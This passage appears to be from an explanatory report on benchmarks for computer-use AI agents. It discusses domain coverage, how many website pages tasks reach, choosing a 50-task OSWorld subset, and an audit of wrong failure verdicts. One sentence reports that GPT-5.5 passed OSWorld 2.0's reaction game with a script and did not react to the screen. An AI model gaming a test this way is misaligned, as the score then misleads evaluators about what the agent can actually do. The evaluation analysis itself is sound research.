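An agent could be excellent at one of these and poor at another. Results can also vary a lot within a single category of one benchmark. *GTA* puts the music database MusicBrainz and the ticket seller Ticketcenter in the same group of websites, but agents had moderate success on the first and much more trouble on the second.

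None of the six rows involves watching a film or playing a game for its own sake. They cover only the tasks around entertainment, such as finding something, paying for it and changing the settings. This is not a serious gap for a personal assistant, because people want to enjoy entertainment themselves.

Some useful requests do depend on the content, though. A parent may want to know whether a film is too frightening for a six-year-old, and a player may want to know why they keep losing at the same point in a game. An agent can sometimes answer from reviews or plot summaries, but sometimes it would have to follow the video or play the game. Benchmarks tend not to test this ability. PersonaCUABench dropped a task because it required watching a video, and GPT-5.5 passed OSWorld 2.0's reaction game with a script instead of reacting to the screen.

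When entertainment tasks leave out the content itself, much of what remains resembles shopping. In RealWebAssist, choosing two seats for a musical involves the same filters and price comparisons as choosing a phone case. An entertainment score based on ticket sites might therefore mostly repeat the shopping score.

### How much of a website the tasks reach

A benchmark can include the right websites for a domain but use only a small part of each. Page coverage, the share of a site's first-level pages that tasks use, was 77% to 81% for *GTA*'s tasks and 11% to 24% for three earlier sets. But Huang and colleagues measured the earlier sets on very different sites: ESPN (sports) for AgentTrek, Under Armour (clothing) for NNetNav, and Casper (mattresses) for WebDS. The 11% for WebDS is therefore not a measure of how thoroughly its tasks cover music databases or policy sites.

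The number of tasks matters as well. If a site has P first-level pages and each task uses one of them at random, n tasks should cover

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/P)ⁿ

On a site with 50 pages, 10 tasks would cover about 18% of them and 80 tasks about 80%. Two task sets chosen the same way could therefore differ in coverage as much as *GTA* and the earlier sets do, just because one is larger. A fair comparison would use the same number of tasks on the same site.

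*GTA*'s method probably improves coverage, because AI agents that explore a site for themselves tend to return to the obvious pages, such as product details, and miss things like rewards programs. *GTA* first maps the site with a crawler that follows links. The system then picks a page, finds others with related content, and gives a language model two of them with instructions to write a question that requires both.

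The measure counts a page as covered if a task uses any part of it. The paper gives a checkout page as an example of a first-level page, although *GTA* has no checkout tasks. The total also excludes pages behind a login. Suppose a ticket shop has 20 public first-level pages and another 10 that show logged-in customers their orders, refunds and seat upgrades. Tasks that use 16 of the public pages have a coverage of 80%, but they reach only 53% of all 30 pages.

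A benchmark's coverage also doesn't show whether its stored answers are correct. People who checked a sample of 100 *GTA* tasks confirmed the stored answer in 87. An agent that answered correctly could lose points on some of the other 13.

*GTA*'s tasks at least require an agent to use the websites. Huang and colleagues had a language model answer information questions from each benchmark using only the snippets Google displays under its search results. The model got 95% of AgentTrek's questions right and 100% of NNetNav's, but only 14% of *GTA*'s. The lower score on *GTA* may come more from requiring two pages per question than from covering more pages.

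### How 50 tasks can rank agents

Full runs are expensive, so Aggarwal and colleagues looked for a small set of OSWorld tasks that would give nearly the same scores as the 295 they had kept. They described each task by how nine agents had done on it. Two tasks are close together if the same agents passed both and failed both. The team then searched for a set of tasks S with the lowest value of

E(S) = 2 × (average distance from a chosen task to any task) − (average distance between chosen tasks) − (average distance between any two tasks)

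The published version also divides by a constant. The first part keeps the chosen tasks typical of the benchmark. The second favors varied sets over ones full of near-duplicates. The third is the same for every possible set.

To test the method, the team chose tasks using eight of the nine agents, then used those tasks to predict the ninth agent's full score. With 32 tasks, the prediction was off by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 6.0 for random sets of the same size and 5.1 for random sets balanced by difficulty. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from averaging over 32 tasks.

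The final set of 50 tasks had an error of 2.2 points for partial scores, which was probably partly luck, because the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. Both are slightly worse than the 4.0 points for balanced random sets of 50.

The order of the nine agents hardly changed at any of these sizes. But the agents ranged from a small open model to Claude Sonnet 5, so they are fairly easy to rank. Close competitors are harder to rank. On the 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6%, both at their low reasoning setting. That 3.2-point gap could easily shrink or disappear on the full set.

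A small set of tasks can rank agents because an agent that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others, so a result on a spreadsheet task is also evidence about email tasks. But finding out whether an agent is unusually good or bad in one domain requires results on that domain's own tasks, and a small set keeps few of them.

| Group | Original OSWorld | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 117 (32%) | 22 (44%) |
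| Several programs | 101 (27%) | 7 (14%) |
| Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird | 78 (21%) | 13 (26%) |
| VS Code, GIMP | 49 (13%) | 7 (14%) |
| Operating system | 24 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| **All** | **369** | **50** |

Part of the shift arose because tasks that use live services were dropped before the selection began. Only one task about the operating system remains, and three of the 13 tasks in the third group use VLC, the media player. An agent that completed all three VLC tasks would have a Wilson interval of 44% to 100% for its success rate.

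The selection can also give misleading scores for new kinds of agents. If all nine agents had found email and spreadsheet tasks equally hard, the method would treat the two as interchangeable and might keep mostly spreadsheet tasks. A new agent that was unusually bad at email would then score too high. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the sets may need to be rechecked as agents' abilities change.

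High scores make domains even harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra earned partial scores above 90% on the team's selections from MyPCBench and CUA-World. The CUA-World selection has 26 tasks, so Astra lost less than three tasks' worth of credit, which is far too little to show which of 22 occupation groups are difficult for it.

### Wrong verdicts on web, workplace and desktop tasks

Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. In five repeated runs on the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 42 tasks every time and never got full credit on six. Those six may be very hard, but a broken task or a faulty checker would produce the same pattern.

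An audit by Dong and colleagues, the best evidence on how common such faults are, found that 15.3% of 150 failure verdicts were wrong. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed. The next table shows the result by benchmark.

| Setting | Benchmark | Runs | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
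|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| Web | VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| Web | AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| Workplace | WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Desktop | OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |

Across the three web benchmarks, 13 of 69 runs had wrong verdicts (18.8%, with an interval of 11% to 30%). The interval for desktop tasks is 10% to 29%, so these results are not evidence that the rate of wrong verdicts differs between web and desktop tasks.

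The workplace result looks more distinctive. If the 13 wrong verdicts were distributed at random among the 93 web and workplace runs, the chance that none would be on a workplace run is about 1.5%. This is some evidence of a real difference, although choosing the comparison after seeing the results makes it look stronger than it is.

The benchmarks' differences in reliability are more likely to come from their checkers than from their subject matter. WorkArena checks specific fields in a business system's records. WebArena's checker compared text, and in one case it rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench uses the open web, where one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The OSWorld runs used the corrected release, so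 the repairs had not removed every fault. A ticket-shop benchmark whose checker examined the order records might be as reliable as WorkArena.

Such faults can distort a comparison between domains. Suppose an agent scores 60% on both web and workplace tasks. If 18.8% of its web failures should have been passes, its real web score is 67.5%, which is 7.5 points above its workplace score. The correction would be somewhat smaller if some of those tasks were broken, because a tester would drop them instead of counting them as passes.

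The audit's own results are uncertain. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers examined, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one group of people. The two models found 14 and 10 cases of a checker rejecting a valid result when they had screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them.

Most of the failures were genuine. The most common cause, found in 36 of the 122 genuine cases, was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, a problem that had little to do with any domain. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results.

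As agents improve, wrong verdicts should make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose faulty tasks and checkers wrongly fail an agent on 4% of a benchmark's tasks, and the agent really fails another 22%. Wrong verdicts are then 4 out of 26 failures, or about 15%, as in the audit. If a better agent really fails only another 4%, half of its failures are wrong verdicts. When such an agent seems weak in one domain, a tester should check that domain's tasks before blaming the agent.
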